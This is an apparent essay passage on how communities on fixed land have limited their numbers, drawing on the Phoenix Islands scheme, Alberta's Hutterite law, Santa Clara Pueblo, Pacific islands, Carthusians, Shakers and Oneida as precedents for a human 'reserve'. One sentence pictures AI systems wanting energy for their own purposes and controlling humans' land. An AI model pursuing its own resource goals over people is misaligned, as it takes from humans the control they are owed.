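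Outsiders had helped to cause this growth. According to Barrie Macdonald, health and hygiene had improved, and missions and government had all but ended warfare and traditional birth control. Notes on Maude's reports of 1937 and 1938 list the prohibition of abortion as one factor in the overpopulation. Outsiders also increased the demand for land, because people now had taxes and church donations to pay. By the mid-1930s the colony had some 76,000 unsettled disputes over land, taro pits and fish traps, about two per inhabitant.

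Maude thought that four islands, and possibly two more, could not support any increase, though he later conceded he had not proved this scientifically. The first proposal to move people elsewhere predated his work. *Papers of Henry Evans and Honor Courtney Maude*, the University of Adelaide's guide to the family's archive, dates it to 1920. In *Colonization of the Phoenix Islands by the Surplus Population* (1937), Maude reported on whether an uninhabited group of islands to the east would suit settlers. Raymond Firth kept an extract from it among his Tikopia papers.

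Britain annexed the Phoenix Islands in 1937, partly for the settlers and partly to protect its aviation interests against the United States. Between 1938 and 1940, some 700 people gave up their land rights at home and moved there. Life was seldom harder than in the Gilberts, but Britain still abandoned the scheme after about twenty years. Barrie Macdonald attributes the abandonment of two of the three settled islands more to administration and money than to any failure of the settlements.

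The scheme was tiny. A British official writing in the 1920s put the population of the Gilberts at 30,000. At 1% growth a year, a population that size adds 700 people in a little over two years. By the late 1970s the population had nearly doubled, to about 56,000. The British government was still looking for more space in 1957, when the colonial secretary, Alan Lennox-Boyd, told Parliament that it had also resettled Gilbertese at Gizo in the Solomon Islands (Hansard, 1957).

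This case reflects badly on the outside power, but it is only a partial test of divided authority. Britain controlled the boundary, approved the move and paid for it. Families chose whether to go and still decided how many children to have, but without the methods their grandparents had used. A fair version would have left the islanders an acceptable way to limit births and told them how much land there would ever be. Britain did neither, and then found the extra islands too difficult to run.

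### Land for Hutterite colonies in Alberta

Alberta did the opposite and restricted land. Hutterites are German-speaking Anabaptists, Protestants who baptise only believers, and live in farming colonies that own property in common. They moved to Canada from South Dakota after the First World War. As they bought more land, neighbouring farmers complained that they could not compete with the colonies, and the Hutterites' pacifism made them even less popular in wartime.

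The province first banned land sales to Hutterites in 1942. Ottawa disallowed that law, and the Legislative Assembly of Alberta's *A Bill to Prohibit the Sale of Lands to Any Hutterites* (1944) replaced it, leaving out the references to enemy aliens that the federal government had objected to. A permanent law, the Communal Property Act, followed in 1947. As introduced, the Legislative Assembly of Alberta's *A Bill Respecting Lands in the Province Held as Communal Property* (1947) limited existing colonies to the land they had owned on 1 March 1944. A new colony could hold up to 6,400 acres and had to be at least 40 miles from any other colony. The bill also restricted the quality of the land, since a new colony could not buy land that was more than half under cultivation.

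From 1951, the acreage allowed to a new colony depended on its zone. The Legislative Assembly of Alberta's *A Bill to amend The Communal Property Act* (1960) replaced the 40-mile rule with a control board, which had to hold a public hearing on each new colony. The provincial cabinet could overrule the board whether it had approved or refused a colony. Hutterites challenged the act in court, but Canada's Supreme Court upheld it unanimously in 1969 as a law about land that affected religion only incidentally, according to The Canadian Encyclopedia's *Communal Properties Act Case*.

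None of this kept the number of colonies down. Just before the 1947 act, Time's *Homes for Hutterites* counted 33 colonies in Alberta with almost 4,000 people. In June 1972 the lawyer P. G. Davies submitted a brief to a provincial committee on behalf of 80 colonies (Davies (1972), *Brief Submitted To Provincial Legislative Committee Re Communal Land Use*). That is growth of about 3.6% a year, which doubles the number every 20 years. The act limited the land each colony could hold but not the total held by all colonies, and Hutterites divide their colonies as they grow. The Encyclopedia of Saskatchewan gives an average of about 100 people per colony, with a new "daughter" colony founded roughly every 15 years.

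The Hutterites kept their large families because they could also settle elsewhere. *Mapping Hutterite Colony Diffusion in North America* (Lehr, McGregor and Hiebert, 2006) shows that colonies unable to buy land near existing ones moved north to the Peace River District or east into Saskatchewan, which had no Hutterite colonies before 1949. Bennett's *Hutterites* describes three large trucks heading east out of Alberta with young men, furniture and farm tools to start the first colony in one district. Five more colonies followed within eight years.

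The province's own comparison suggests that the law made little difference to how Hutterites lived. In the repeal debate, committee member French reported that Montana, which had no restrictions, had 22 colonies averaging 88 people and 10,920 acres (Legislative Assembly of Alberta, 1972). Alberta's colonies had about as much land, averaging about 10,240 acres. Saskatchewan had an informal agreement on colony size and location, and its colonies averaged 77 people on a similar amount of land. Hutterites evidently had their own idea of the right size for a colony. They told the committee that they also did not want colonies too close together, and that a new one needed their elders' approval.

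During the same debate another member, Taylor, suggested that communal land should take up no more than 3% or 4% of the arable land in any municipality. This would have been much closer to a fixed endowment, because dividing a colony would not have created a right to more land, but the group could still have moved to the next province.

The act was repealed in 1973, after 26 years. French's committee had concluded that it conflicted with the province's new Bill of Rights, and historyofrights.ca's *Hutterites* describes how newspapers and community groups had stopped supporting it. Population had little to do with the repeal. The committee replaced the act with voluntary guidelines, including a distance of 15 miles between colonies. Taylor complained that these could not be enforced, and that 84% of the signatures on submissions to the committee had asked for some control. A reserve's endowment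 could change in the same way if opinion shifted within the outside power, and it could shrink as easily as grow.

The act shows why the residents of a reserve should worry about who decides how much land they get. Alberta's farmers wanted the same fields as the Hutterites and had far more votes, so competitors for the land decided how much the Hutterites could have. AI systems that want energy for their own purposes would be in a similar position to the farmers.

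### Santa Clara Pueblo and its membership rule

In the third arrangement, the outside power stayed out of a decision it could have taken over. Santa Clara Pueblo, a Native American tribe in northern New Mexico, had about 1,200 members on its reservation and 150 elsewhere in the 1970s. In 1939 its council adopted a written membership rule that admitted the children of men who married outside the tribe but not the children of women who did, and barred outsiders from ever becoming members.

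Julia Martinez, a member, married a Navajo man in 1941. Their children grew up on the reservation and spoke Tewa, the tribe's language. Because of the rule, they could not vote in tribal elections or hold secular office, could not inherit their mother's home or her interest in the communal land, and had no right to stay after her death. Martinez and her daughter Audrey sued under the Indian Civil Rights Act of 1968, which requires tribes to give everyone in their jurisdiction the equal protection of their laws.

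This rule governs membership, not births, but it affects how many people have a claim on the land. Take a tribe of 100 men and 100 women in which a fifth of each marry outsiders and every couple has two children. The 80 couples who married within the tribe have 160 children and the 20 men who married out have 40, so the next generation has 200 members, as before. If the children of the 20 women who married out also counted, there would be 240. At the same rate of mixed marriage, the tribe would then grow by a fifth in each generation even though no couple had more than two children. A rule that treated men and women alike could also keep the numbers level, for example by admitting only half the children of each mixed marriage, though families would probably not accept that.

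The trial court ruled for the Pueblo. It thought the people of Santa Clara should decide which traditions to keep, because they had to live with the decision, and that overriding them would "destroy cultural identity under the guise of saving it". The appeals court reversed, because the rule was fairly recent and discriminated by sex. The Pueblo's lawyers had argued that the rule was only an older, unwritten custom put in writing.

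In 1978 the U.S. Supreme Court ruled for the Pueblo, seven to one, without deciding whether the rule was fair. It held that the tribe was immune from such suits, and that Congress had let federal courts enforce the 1968 act against tribes only by reviewing whether a tribe was holding somebody unlawfully. Other complaints belonged in the tribe's own institutions. Justice Byron White objected that the Santa Clara council both made the rules and judged the complaints, so Martinez could appeal only to the body she was accusing.

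The council decided who belonged, the federal courts declined to interfere, and the rule had stood for 39 years by the time of the judgment. The rule is a better example of durability than the Phoenix scheme or the Alberta act, but an outside power that respects a community's choices may also leave the people harmed by them without help.

Even here the federal government kept control of the methods. The 1968 act barred tribes from jailing anyone for more than six months or fining them more than $500 for a single offence, so a tribe could not have used heavy penalties to enforce a limit on births. The Court also repeated that Congress could limit, modify or eliminate tribal self-government, and could open the federal courts to people like Martinez whenever it chose.

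## Whether other island societies really chose their limits

A reserve whose residents set their own population limit depends on their ability to keep to it. Tikopia suggests that the people of a small island can do this for a long time, although famine, war and desperate voyages may also have kept their numbers down. If other island peoples also limited their own numbers, people on fixed land may tend to develop some kind of restraint. But if hunger, disease, war and emigration usually kept island populations down, Tikopia was an exception and a reserve would have little precedent.

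### Custom or hunger

The English biologist Carr-Saunders made the fullest early case for regulation in *The Population Problem* (1922). He started from what he called the optimum number, the population at which a group with given skills and a definite territory gets the most food per person. With fewer people, there are too few workers, and with more, each extra worker adds less. The optimum can be well below carrying capacity. For example, an atoll that could keep 1,000 people alive might provide the most food per person with a population of 600.

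Carr-Saunders found evidence in reports on hunting and farming peoples around the world that almost all of them practised at least one of three customs: long abstention from sex, abortion and infanticide. He thought these customs could keep a population near its optimum size without anyone calculating it. Neighbouring groups compete, and a group near its optimum is better fed and stronger, so its customs outlast those of its rivals. People come to feel that three children, say, is the right number, and relatives and neighbours enforce it. He also allowed for some "semi-conscious" adjustment, since people who know exactly where their land ends can see when there are too many people to feed. He thought this had failed in some places, including India, China and Egypt.

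In 1962 the zoologist V. C. Wynne-Edwards made a similar argument about animals. He suggested that starlings gathering in huge flocks at dusk are in effect taking a census, and that crowded birds then breed less, which spares the food supply for all of them.

Most biologists came to reject this for much the same reason that Hardin distrusted conscience. Birds that bred without regard to the population's size would leave more chicks than those that held back. The ornithologist David Lack had a simpler explanation for small clutches. Parents with too many chicks cannot feed them, so birds that lay a moderate number of eggs leave the most descendants.

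The objection is weaker against Carr-Saunders than against Wynne-Edwards, because people can punish each other. In Fiji, according to a report Carr-Saunders quotes, a woman's relatives took it as an insult if she had another child within three or four years, and felt bound to avenge it in public. Also, as with Hardin's argument, children from large families need not have large families themselves.

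The anthropologists Daniel Bates and Susan Lees applied something like Lack's reasoning to human societies in *The Myth of Population Regulation* (1979). They argued that parents who spaced births or killed a newborn did so for the good of their own household, and that a stable population does not prove anyone was trying to keep it stable.

These two kinds of restraint can be far apart. Suppose a mother has eight children in quick succession and 35% of them reach adulthood, because she cannot nurse and carry them all. She ends up with 2.8 grown children on average. If she raises only five, four years apart, and 60% reach adulthood, she ends up with 3. Her restraint gives her more grown children, and if every couple in a village did the same, the population would grow by half in each generation.

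Much of Carr-Saunders's own evidence fits this pattern. Australian informants told several observers that a woman on the march could not carry two infants, which is a reason to space children that has nothing to do with how many people the land can feed. One group, the Mining, did say that there would not be enough food for everybody if they increased too fast. In the 1970s the demographers John and Pat Caldwell found that Yoruba couples in Nigeria traditionally abstained from sex for a long period after each birth, mainly to protect the baby's health, and still had large families.

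John Caldwell returned to the subject in 2003 with Bruce Caldwell, in *Pretransitional Population Control and Equilibrium*, and was sceptical that societies before the modern fall in fertility had deliberately kept their numbers level. Births and deaths must have nearly balanced over the long run. Rough guesses put the population at 5 million in 10,000 BC and 250 million at the time of Christ, which implies average growth of about 0.04% a year. But either steady restraint or long periods of growth repeatedly cancelled by plague and famine could produce an average that low.

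The two sides do predict different things, and four checks would separate them if the records were good enough.

1. A stated limit. Did people say how many children, or how many residents, were enough, and did they give the land as the reason?
2. Births before deaths. As the land filled up, did families raise fewer children before hunger and sickness began to kill more people?
3. Spare capacity. Did the population stay well below what the land could feed?
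4. Missing failures. Do the known cases include communities that starved, fled or fought over land, or only those that looked orderly when visitors arrived?

### Two children on Vaitupu

Carr-Saunders had many reports of stated limits. In Radak, a chain of atolls in the Marshall Islands, a mother could bring up three children and had to bury any later baby alive. In the Gilbert Islands the law allowed a couple four children, and the husband decided how many of them would live, depending on how much land there was to divide.

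The list is shorter than it looks, though, because it counts some islands twice. For the "Kingsmill Islands" he gives a maximum of three children, enforced by abortion, but Kingsmill is an old European name for the Gilberts. He also gives almost the same sentence twice about islanders who killed later children for fear of running out of food, once under the Murray Islands and once under the eastern islands of the Torres Strait, which include the Murray Islands. These were remarks by travellers and missionaries, which he had to accept largely as reported.

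Writers on population often mention a two-child rule in the Ellice Islands. The claim comes from the missionary George Turner's *Samoa a Hundred Years Ago and Long Before* (1884), which describes seven of the islands one by one and reports a two-child law on only one of them.

| Island | What Turner reports | Enforced by law? |
|---|---|---|
| Vaitupu | Infanticide; two children to a family, for fear of food shortage | Yes |
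| Nukufetau | Infanticide; one child to a family, sometimes a second on payment of a fine | Yes |
| Funafuti | Infanticide by drowning, to keep families small | No |
| Nukulaelae | Abortion, to keep the population down; no killing after birth | Not mentioned |
| Nanumea | Abortion and infanticide, to keep the population down | Not mentioned |
| Niutao, Nanumanga | Nothing on the subject | Not mentioned |

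Turner's account is still the best evidence of stated limits outside Tikopia. People on five of the seven islands limited births or killed newborns. Turner says they did this to control the size of the family or the population, except on Nukufetau, where he gives no reason. He links the law on Vaitupu directly to food. His account of Funafuti is less certain, because Carr-Saunders gives a different version in which mothers could keep every other child.

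Nobody can have followed either law strictly for long. If 400 people lived on an island, every couple kept two children, and a quarter of those children died before becoming parents, about 130 people would be left after four generations. Under a one-child law, 400 people would shrink to 25 in the same time even if every child survived. Perhaps families could replace a child who died, or the laws applied only in hungry years, or people often broke them. Turner gives no head counts that would settle this. When he visited in 1876, Samoan pastors already lived on several of the islands, so people were probably describing the old rules to him from memory.

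Scholars also disagree about whether such reports understate or overstate infanticide. Carr-Saunders thought observers who liked the islanders played it down because they could not reconcile it with people they found gentle. The anthropologist Brewis (1995), in *Fertility and Analogy in Pacific Palaeodemography*, thinks early accounts overstate it and often misread it. Both could be true of different writers, but it would be unwise to rely heavily on any single traveller's account.

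### A rule about something else

A society can also have a strict rule on births that has nothing to do with the size of its population. The Siraya of southern Taiwan are the standard example. In 1628 the Dutch missionary Candidius reported that a Siraya woman was not allowed to give birth until her early or middle thirties. If she became pregnant before then, priestesses ended the pregnancy by massaging her womb hard over several days. Malthus took this as a population limit of the kind expected on an island.

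The anthropologist John Shepherd came to a different conclusion in *Marriage and Mandatory Abortion among the 17th-Century Siraya* (1995). As Götmark summarises it, the Siraya population was fairly sparse, deer were plentiful, and there is no sign that anyone was starving. Men married at about 20 but did not move in with their wives until 40 or later. Until then they hunted deer, fought neighbouring villages, and earned rank by taking heads. Wives with children would have interfered with this. Several other peoples on Taiwan lived in a similar way, but apparently only the Siraya required abortions.

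Götmark objects that the Siraya may have been well fed because they had few children. That is possible, and Shepherd does not seem to have considered it. But the objection concerns the rule's effect, and the dispute is about its purpose. The effect could have been large. A woman who first gave birth at 34 and then had a child every three years until her early forties would have about three. If one died young, the other two would replace their parents, and the population would stay level.

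The Siraya may therefore have held their numbers steady as a by-product of warfare. A limit of this kind lasts only as long as people care about the purpose it really serves. The Dutch promoted Christian marriage, which Shepherd thinks women welcomed or at least accepted, and in 1641 they banished the priestesses. If villagers had seen the rule as protection for their land, they would have had a reason to look for a substitute.

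### Births that fell for other reasons

If families were limiting an island's population, they should have raised fewer children as the land filled up, in ordinary years, before any famine. Checking this would require several population counts from the decades when an island was filling up, and no Pacific island has them from before European contact. Archaeologists instead estimate past populations from house sites, radiocarbon dates and later censuses, and their estimates vary widely with the assumptions. For example, a population of fifty settlers would grow to about 1,000 in a thousand years at 0.3% a year, but to about 7,300 at 0.5%.

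In a review of *The Growth and Collapse of Pacific Island Societies*, edited by Patrick Kirch and Jean-Louis Rallu, the archaeologist Hunt (2009) says this sensitivity should make people wary of any specific claim about prehistoric population numbers.

Records from after contact show that storms and hunger killed large numbers of people. About 20% of the people on the atoll of Kapingamarangi died in a single famine in 1916–17. On Mokil and Pingelap, a typhoon in the mid-nineteenth century killed so many that geneticists could still detect the effect in the islanders' descendants. Brewis argues from cases like these that island populations also rose and fell repeatedly before contact. Kirch had proposed in 1984 that they climbed smoothly to a plateau.

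Births could also be low without anyone choosing to limit them. Three infections that reduce fertility were in the Pacific before Europeans came. Malaria, which was confined to the western islands, causes high fevers that can kill a fetus. Hookworm makes pregnant women severely anaemic. Filariasis, a worm infection that mosquitoes carry, can swell the genitals or breasts until sex, childbirth or nursing is impossible.

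Gonorrhoea, which arrived with European ships, was far worse. Women on Yap who had finished their childbearing years by 1966 had borne an average of two children. On the atoll of Ulithi in 1949 the average was about one, and 58% of the women had never borne a child. Infection alone had brought Ulithi to the birth rate that Nukufetau's law prescribed. At the other extreme, the descendants of the *Bounty* mutineers on Pitcairn had more than eleven children per woman.

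Brewis accepts that islanders also limited births deliberately. Early visitors reported infanticide from the Marianas to New Zealand, though not on Yap or Tonga, and accounts of Samoa contradicted each other. Visitors also reported abortion by massage almost everywhere except New Zealand, and abortion seems to have become more common as Europeans suppressed infanticide. But nobody has shown that islanders used these methods more when land was short, and Brewis calls the connection "speculative at best".

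There is some evidence that islanders used population controls less when land was plentiful. Many populations that had lost most of their people in the nineteenth century later recovered, although they knew how to prevent births. Carr-Saunders expected this, since parents have little reason to kill newborns when disease is already killing their children. But falling death rates and better treatment for disease would also have produced a recovery.

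Hunt's explanation lies between the two camps. Research on the atolls of Tokelau showed that the population grew about as fast as Pitcairn's. Hunt thinks that cases like this, in which families make their own decisions about children and keep up contacts with other islands, undermine the idea of cultures as "self-regulating homeostatic systems". On this view, populations seldom reach carrying capacity because individuals avoid the risks of living on the edge of their food supply, with each household looking after itself.

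This seems the most plausible account of the evidence, but it is of little use to a reserve that shares its endowment equally. Such a reserve would need a public limit, and public limits are the least supported part of the island record.

### Three-quarters full

The most quoted number in this debate comes from the geographer Tim Bayliss-Smith, who in 1974 modelled food production on the Polynesian Outliers, small islands that Polynesians settled to the west of Polynesia proper. He treated carrying capacity as the result of a series of limits on farming, some ecological and some cultural, and calculated it from the area of farmland, the productivity of the crops and what people ate. In its simplest form, the calculation is

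capacity = (cropland × food energy per hectare) ÷ (food energy each person needs from crops).

Bayliss-Smith compared the result with estimates of the population before European contact, and found that the populations of the Outliers and other atolls were at about 70–80% of capacity. He thought this agreed well with reports that islanders regulated their numbers.

Each of the inputs is uncertain, as is the population they are compared with, and modest errors can change the result substantially. For example, an invented atoll has 100 hectares of crops that yield 5 million kilocalories per hectare a year. If people need 2,000 kilocalories a day and get three-quarters of them from crops and the rest from fish, the atoll can feed 913 people. With 685 residents, it is 75% full.

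| Assumption | Population | Capacity | Share of capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 685 | 913 | 75% |
| Yields are 20% lower | 685 | 731 | 94% |
| Yields are 20% higher | 685 | 1,096 | 63% |
| Half the diet is fish | 685 | 1,370 | 50% |
| An epidemic killed a fifth of the people before the count | 856 | 913 | 94% |

The epidemic in the last row is a serious possibility. European diseases often reached islands before the first population counts, and Kirch estimated that the population of one district of Maui, in Hawaii, fell six- to eightfold in the fifty years after contact. Yields measured in the twentieth century may also differ from what islanders harvested two hundred years earlier.

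Even if the 70–80% figure is right, it does not show that islanders deliberately limited their numbers. A population at 75% of capacity that grows by 1.4% a year, the rate on Tikopia between 1929 and 1952, fills the island in about 21 years. Starting from 70% it takes about 26 years, and from 80% about 16. Atoll populations that had been there for centuries cannot all have been about to fill their islands for the first time, so something was limiting their numbers. It could have been deliberate regulation, but regular disasters would give the same average.

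If a famine like the one on Kapingamarangi killed a fifth of the people every 16 years, and the population grew by 1.4% a year in between, it would swing between about 67% and 84% of capacity and average 75%, without anyone limiting births. If it grew by only 0.5% a year, one such famine every 45 years would have the same effect. A single estimate for each island cannot distinguish this pattern from a population that stays at 75% because families stop at three children. To tell the difference, researchers would need counts taken several decades apart, before and after a storm.

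An outside power overseeing a reserve would face the same difficulty if it looked only at average population. A steady long-run average might mean that the residents were governing themselves well or that they were starving at regular intervals.

### Rapa Nui

Rapa Nui, or Easter Island, used to be the best-known example of an island that failed to limit its population. In the popular version, which Jared Diamond's *Collapse* (2005) made famous, the islanders felled their forest, outgrew their food supply and fought each other, so that Europeans in the eighteenth century found only 1,500 to 3,000 survivors. For this to be true, the population must once have been much larger, and estimates of its peak have ranged from about 7,000 to more than 25,000. The highest came from multiplying the island's area by 150 people per square kilometre, even though Rapa Nui is cooler and gets less sun than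 most of Polynesia.

In *Rain, Sun, Soil, and Sweat* (2017), Puleston, Ladefoged and colleagues tried to calculate the population from how much food the island could grow. They set up six weather stations, sampled soils, and concluded that about 3,100 hectares, or 19% of the island, could have grown sweet potatoes without irrigation. The yield depended heavily on how much nitrogen the soil gained each year, which nobody had measured reliably, so they ran their model with a low value and one four times as high. The low value gave a yield of 1.5 tonnes per hectare and an average population of about 3,500, while the high value gave 5.1 tonnes and about 17,500 people.

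If 3,000 people lived there when the Dutch arrived in 1722, the island was 86% full on the first assumption and 17% full on the second. Whether the islanders were crowded therefore depends on one unmeasured quantity in the soil. Atoll estimates that rest on a single figure for yields deserve the same suspicion.

Research since then supports the smaller population estimate. In 2024 Dylan Davis and colleagues used satellite images to map the island's rock gardens, plots that farmers covered with broken stone to protect the soil. They found less than one square kilometre of them, compared with earlier estimates of about 4 to 21, and concluded that the island could have supported only a few thousand people. People grew some food outside the rock gardens, so this estimate may be a little low.

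In the same year, J. Víctor Moreno-Mayar and colleagues published the genomes of 15 islanders who lived between about 1670 and 1950. Descendants of the survivors of a population crash share long stretches of DNA, and the researchers found no sign of a crash in the seventeenth century. The population seems to have grown slowly until Peruvian slave raiders and smallpox devastated the island in the 1860s. Fifteen people is a small sample, but the genetic evidence agrees with the independent evidence from the gardens.

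So Rapa Nui probably did not collapse before Europeans came, which removes the most famous warning about islands without limits. But this does not make the island a model of restraint, because the genetic evidence suggests its population was still growing slowly when the raids began and had not settled at a limit. There is also no record of a rule like Vaitupu's.

### Mangaia, Mangareva and the empty islands

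Kirch gives better examples of failure by comparing Tikopia with Mangaia, in the Cook Islands, and Mangareva, in French Polynesia. Settlers on all three islands cleared forest and wiped out many of the birds. All three peoples also eventually lost or killed off their pigs, so Tikopia's famous decision to kill its pigs cannot be what set it apart.

On Mangaia, people cleared the old volcanic hills until little but ferns would grow there. They came to depend on irrigated taro in the valley bottoms, which made up only a few per cent of the island. Warriors fought over these plots, and the winning chief shared them out among his followers. On Mangareva, large trees became so scarce that early European visitors saw the islanders using rafts instead of canoes. Mangarevan traditions include accounts of famine, war and cannibalism.

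Mangaia had perhaps 3,000 people on 52 square kilometres when Europeans arrived, or about 58 per square kilometre, compared with 278 on Tikopia in 1929. Hunger and violence kept the populations of Mangaia and Mangareva within what the land could feed. Neither society died out, so they lasted about as well as Tikopia, but their people had much worse lives.

Polynesians once lived on Pitcairn and Henderson, and on Nihoa and Necker in the Hawaiian chain, but all four islands were empty when Europeans reached them, so nobody could ask their people about customs on family size. Suppose 100 islands are inhabited at first, and half have customs that limit births. If each century wipes out 10% of the communities with such customs and 30% of those without, about 30 communities with them and 8 without them survive after five centuries. A visitor would then find these customs on nearly four out of five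 inhabited islands, although only half of the original communities had them.

Carr-Saunders would have recognised this as his own mechanism, in which useful customs outlast harmful ones. It supports the view that restraint helps a community survive, but it also means that the surviving islands make restraint look more common than it was. If storms had struck at random, the survivors would have looked just as successful even if their customs had done nothing to save them.

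Kirch thought that size might partly explain the difference between Tikopia and Mangaia. Mangaia was more than ten times as large, and its people divided into rival valley groups. If that is right, a reserve of millions could easily split in the same way. Geology is a strong competing explanation, however. Mangaia's rocks are roughly 20 million years old and rain has leached out most of their nutrients, whereas Tikopia's volcano is less than 100,000 years old and its soils recovered after the early clearing. With soils as poor as Mangaia's, farmers might have fought over taro on a much smaller island too.

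## Monasteries, communes and villages that capped their numbers

Most of the island evidence is hearsay about customs that were already dying out. Monasteries, communes and some villages wrote their rules down or had members who could explain them to visitors, so we can more easily find out what the limit was, who made it and why it ended. But nearly all of these groups could recruit outsiders or send people away. A human reserve might be able to do neither, so even a limit that lasted for centuries with a steady supply of recruits may be a poor guide to what would work there.

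### Thirteen monks in the Chartreuse mountains

The Carthusians are Catholic hermits who live in separate cells within a monastery and meet for a few services each day. Bruno of Cologne and six companions founded their first house in 1084, in a high, cold valley in south-eastern France. About forty years later the fifth prior, Guigo, wrote down the house's customs for friends who had asked for them.

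*The Consuetudines of Guigo I, 5th Prior of the Carthusian Order*, in Ginex's English version, limits the house to thirteen monks. The house had fewer than that when Guigo wrote. It could take a fourteenth only if it could afford him and he was so upright and useful that it would hardly find another like him. Lay brothers, who took vows but did much of the practical work, were to number sixteen.

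He based the number on what the valley could produce from crops and cattle. He left out gifts because they might not come again, and the men already admitted would still have to eat. If the house had too many people to feed, the monks would have to beg or wander, which horrified him. He advised his successors to reduce the number further if the valley ever failed to support it, and wrote that the present monks would rather be fewer than beg or wander.

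Another of the customs barred the house from owning anything outside its boundary, including fields, vineyards, churches and tithes. This kept the monks from getting round the limit by acquiring more land, which was the normal course for a monastery that outgrew its own and which many took in the twelfth century. Because Guigo's monks had fixed their own endowment, they are closer to a reserve than their size suggests.

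The cap was easy to enforce because nobody is born in a monastery, so the prior only had to refuse applicants. He had at least a year to observe a lay brother before accepting him for good. If a man who had fled or been expelled asked to come back, the prior consulted the community and considered, among other things, how many brothers it already had. A man they turned down could join another religious house.

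When Guigo wrote, the house had more lay brothers than its limit of sixteen because some had grown too old or weak to work and the monks had taken in others to replace them. Guigo proposed to leave the frail brothers' places unfilled as they died, rather than send anyone away. An earlier visitor had counted more than twenty lay brothers, according to Catholic Answers, a Catholic reference site. The same entry cites Peter the Venerable, abbot of Cluny, who reported that the Carthusians had fixed their number at thirteen monks and eighteen lay brothers. Either the house had raised the limit on lay brothers by two or one of the figures is slightly wrong.

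The order relaxed its limit of thirteen monks per house as it grew. Some later houses had twice as many cells, and by the early sixteenth century there were nearly two hundred houses, so a man who found one full could try another. The current *Statutes* of the Carthusian Order still commit each house to living on its own annual income and repeat Guigo's horror of begging, but the chapters on property and stability set no limit on numbers. The mother house's income no longer comes only from its valley, since the monks sell a herbal liqueur, Chartreuse, around the world. Guigo's principle that a house should live within its income has therefore lasted about nine centuries, much longer than his limit of thirteen. The French Revolution, not overcrowding, drove the monks out in 1792, and since their return they have had more trouble finding recruits than turning them away.

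### Celibacy without enough converts

The Shakers are an example of a celibate community that ran short of recruits. They are a Protestant sect that began in England in the mid-eighteenth century and came to America in 1774 with their leader, Ann Lee. Members own everything in common, confess their sins and abstain from sex. They chose celibacy to imitate Christ rather than to reach a particular population, but no rule could limit births more strictly.

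Estimates of the peak number of Shakers, in the first half of the nineteenth century, differ. WBUR's *With new member in Maine, the number of Shakers in the U.S* (2025) gives 5,000, and Michigan Public's *The Stewards Of A Disappearing Faith* (2016) gives 6,000. Historians who work from census records tend to put the figure nearer 4,000. The later numbers are firmer. The Los Angeles Times' *Vanishing Shakers Leave Lasting Legacy* gives a total of no more than 1,000 in 1905, and the US religious census of 1926, which American Religious Ecologies has put online, counted 192.

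On 3 November 2026 Sister June Carpenter died at Sabbathday Lake in Maine, the last active Shaker community. WGAN's *One of the Few Remaining Shakers Dies in New Gloucester at 88* (2026) lists those who remain: Brother Arnold Hadd; Sister April Baxter, who joined in 2025; and Mac Imes, a novice who came in 2026.

For a long time, the Shakers took many children from outside into their villages. According to *Smithsonian* magazine, they often raised orphans to adulthood, and they also took in "Winter Shakers", who worked in exchange for shelter through the cold months. *Tyringham by the Numbers* (Paterwic, 2013) compiles population counts for one small village in Massachusetts, from which the number of children can be found by subtracting the adults from the total.

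| Year | All Shakers at Tyringham | Adults | Children |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1820 | 92 | 73 | 19 |
| 1830 | 101 | 69 | 32 |
| 1840 | 107 | 64 | 43 |
| 1850 | 91 | 46 | 45 |
| 1855 | 77 | 37 | 40 |

Between 1820 and 1840 the Shaker village at Tyringham grew by about a sixth while it was losing adults, so the loss did not show in the total population for a generation. By 1855 it had half as many adults as in 1820, and children outnumbered them. Most of the children there in 1830 were indentured, meaning that a parent or guardian had signed them over to the Shakers until they came of age (Paterwic 2003). Few children in any Shaker village stayed once they grew up, and Tyringham closed in 1875.

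In a community without births, the number of adults settles at the number of lasting recruits per year multiplied by the average number of years they stay. The dwelling house at Sabbathday Lake has room for 70. If people stay for 35 years on average, keeping it full takes two lasting recruits a year, or twenty newcomers a year if only one in ten stays.

According to WBUR, anyone who wants to join the Shakers must be single, healthy, free of debt and without dependants, and can become a full member only after five years in the village. Hadd told Michael Graham that he lacked the faith to join. Graham has worked at the village ever since and now directs it. More than a thousand people belong to a society of friends who share Shaker values but cannot commit to the life. When two Shakers were left, Hadd told the Associated Press (2017) that others had joined over the past decade but none had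 stayed.

Smithsonian also reports that Sabbathday Lake stopped accepting members in 1961. If so, the ban did not last, since Hadd entered nearly half a century ago and Carpenter joined in 1989.

Leaving was easy, at least for couples. According to the Los Angeles Times, a man and woman who fell in love at the Shaker village in Canterbury, New Hampshire, left with a blessing, a sack of flour, a horse and $100. Paterwic (2008) found that elders commonly transferred members from one Shaker family or village to another until the middle of the twentieth century. These transfers evened out shortages for a while but could not add to the total membership, and village after village closed as it shrank.

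The Shakers have kept their rule of celibacy for some 250 years, longer than most political constitutions have lasted, and it has left them with almost no members. A reserve meant to sustain a human population clearly needs more than a durable rule.

### Births by permission at Oneida

Two American communes tried something closer to what a reserve would need, which is to have children but limit their number. The preacher John Humphrey Noyes, who taught that people could live without sin, founded the earlier one, the Oneida Community, in New York State in 1848. Members shared their property and practised "complex marriage", in which every man was the husband of every woman and exclusive attachments were considered wrong.

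Noyes combined this with strict control of births, requiring men to have intercourse without ejaculating, which he called male continence. His wife had lost four babies in five pregnancies, and he wanted to spare women from bearing children they had not chosen. Young men learned the method with women past menopause until the community trusted them. The community soon passed two hundred people but had roughly two births a year or fewer in its first twenty years, so most men evidently complied.

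In 1869 Noyes decided that the community could afford more children and started a breeding programme he called stirpiculture. Men and women applied to become parents, and Noyes, with senior members and for a time a formal committee, approved or refused each pairing on spiritual and physical grounds. In a 1923 paper, Hilda Herrick Noyes and George Wallingford Noyes counted 58 live births in the decade after 1869. The community had close to 300 members by then, so this was about 20 births a year per thousand people, half the American rate at the time. John Humphrey Noyes himself fathered at least nine of the children.

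Both policies worked in the narrow sense that Oneida had few children while it was poor and more after it grew rich making animal traps and silk thread. Enforcement relied on members' belief in Noyes, on living in one large house without privacy, and on "mutual criticism", sessions in which a group told a member his or her faults.

It lasted about thirty years. By the late 1870s Noyes was old and had tried to pass the leadership to a son who did not share the faith. Members quarrelled over who should have authority over young people's sexual lives, and many of the young wanted ordinary marriages. Clergymen from outside were campaigning against the community, and in June 1879 Noyes fled to Canada, fearing arrest. That August the members gave up complex marriage at his suggestion, and many soon married. On 1 January 1881 they turned the community into a joint-stock company, which later became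 famous for silverware.

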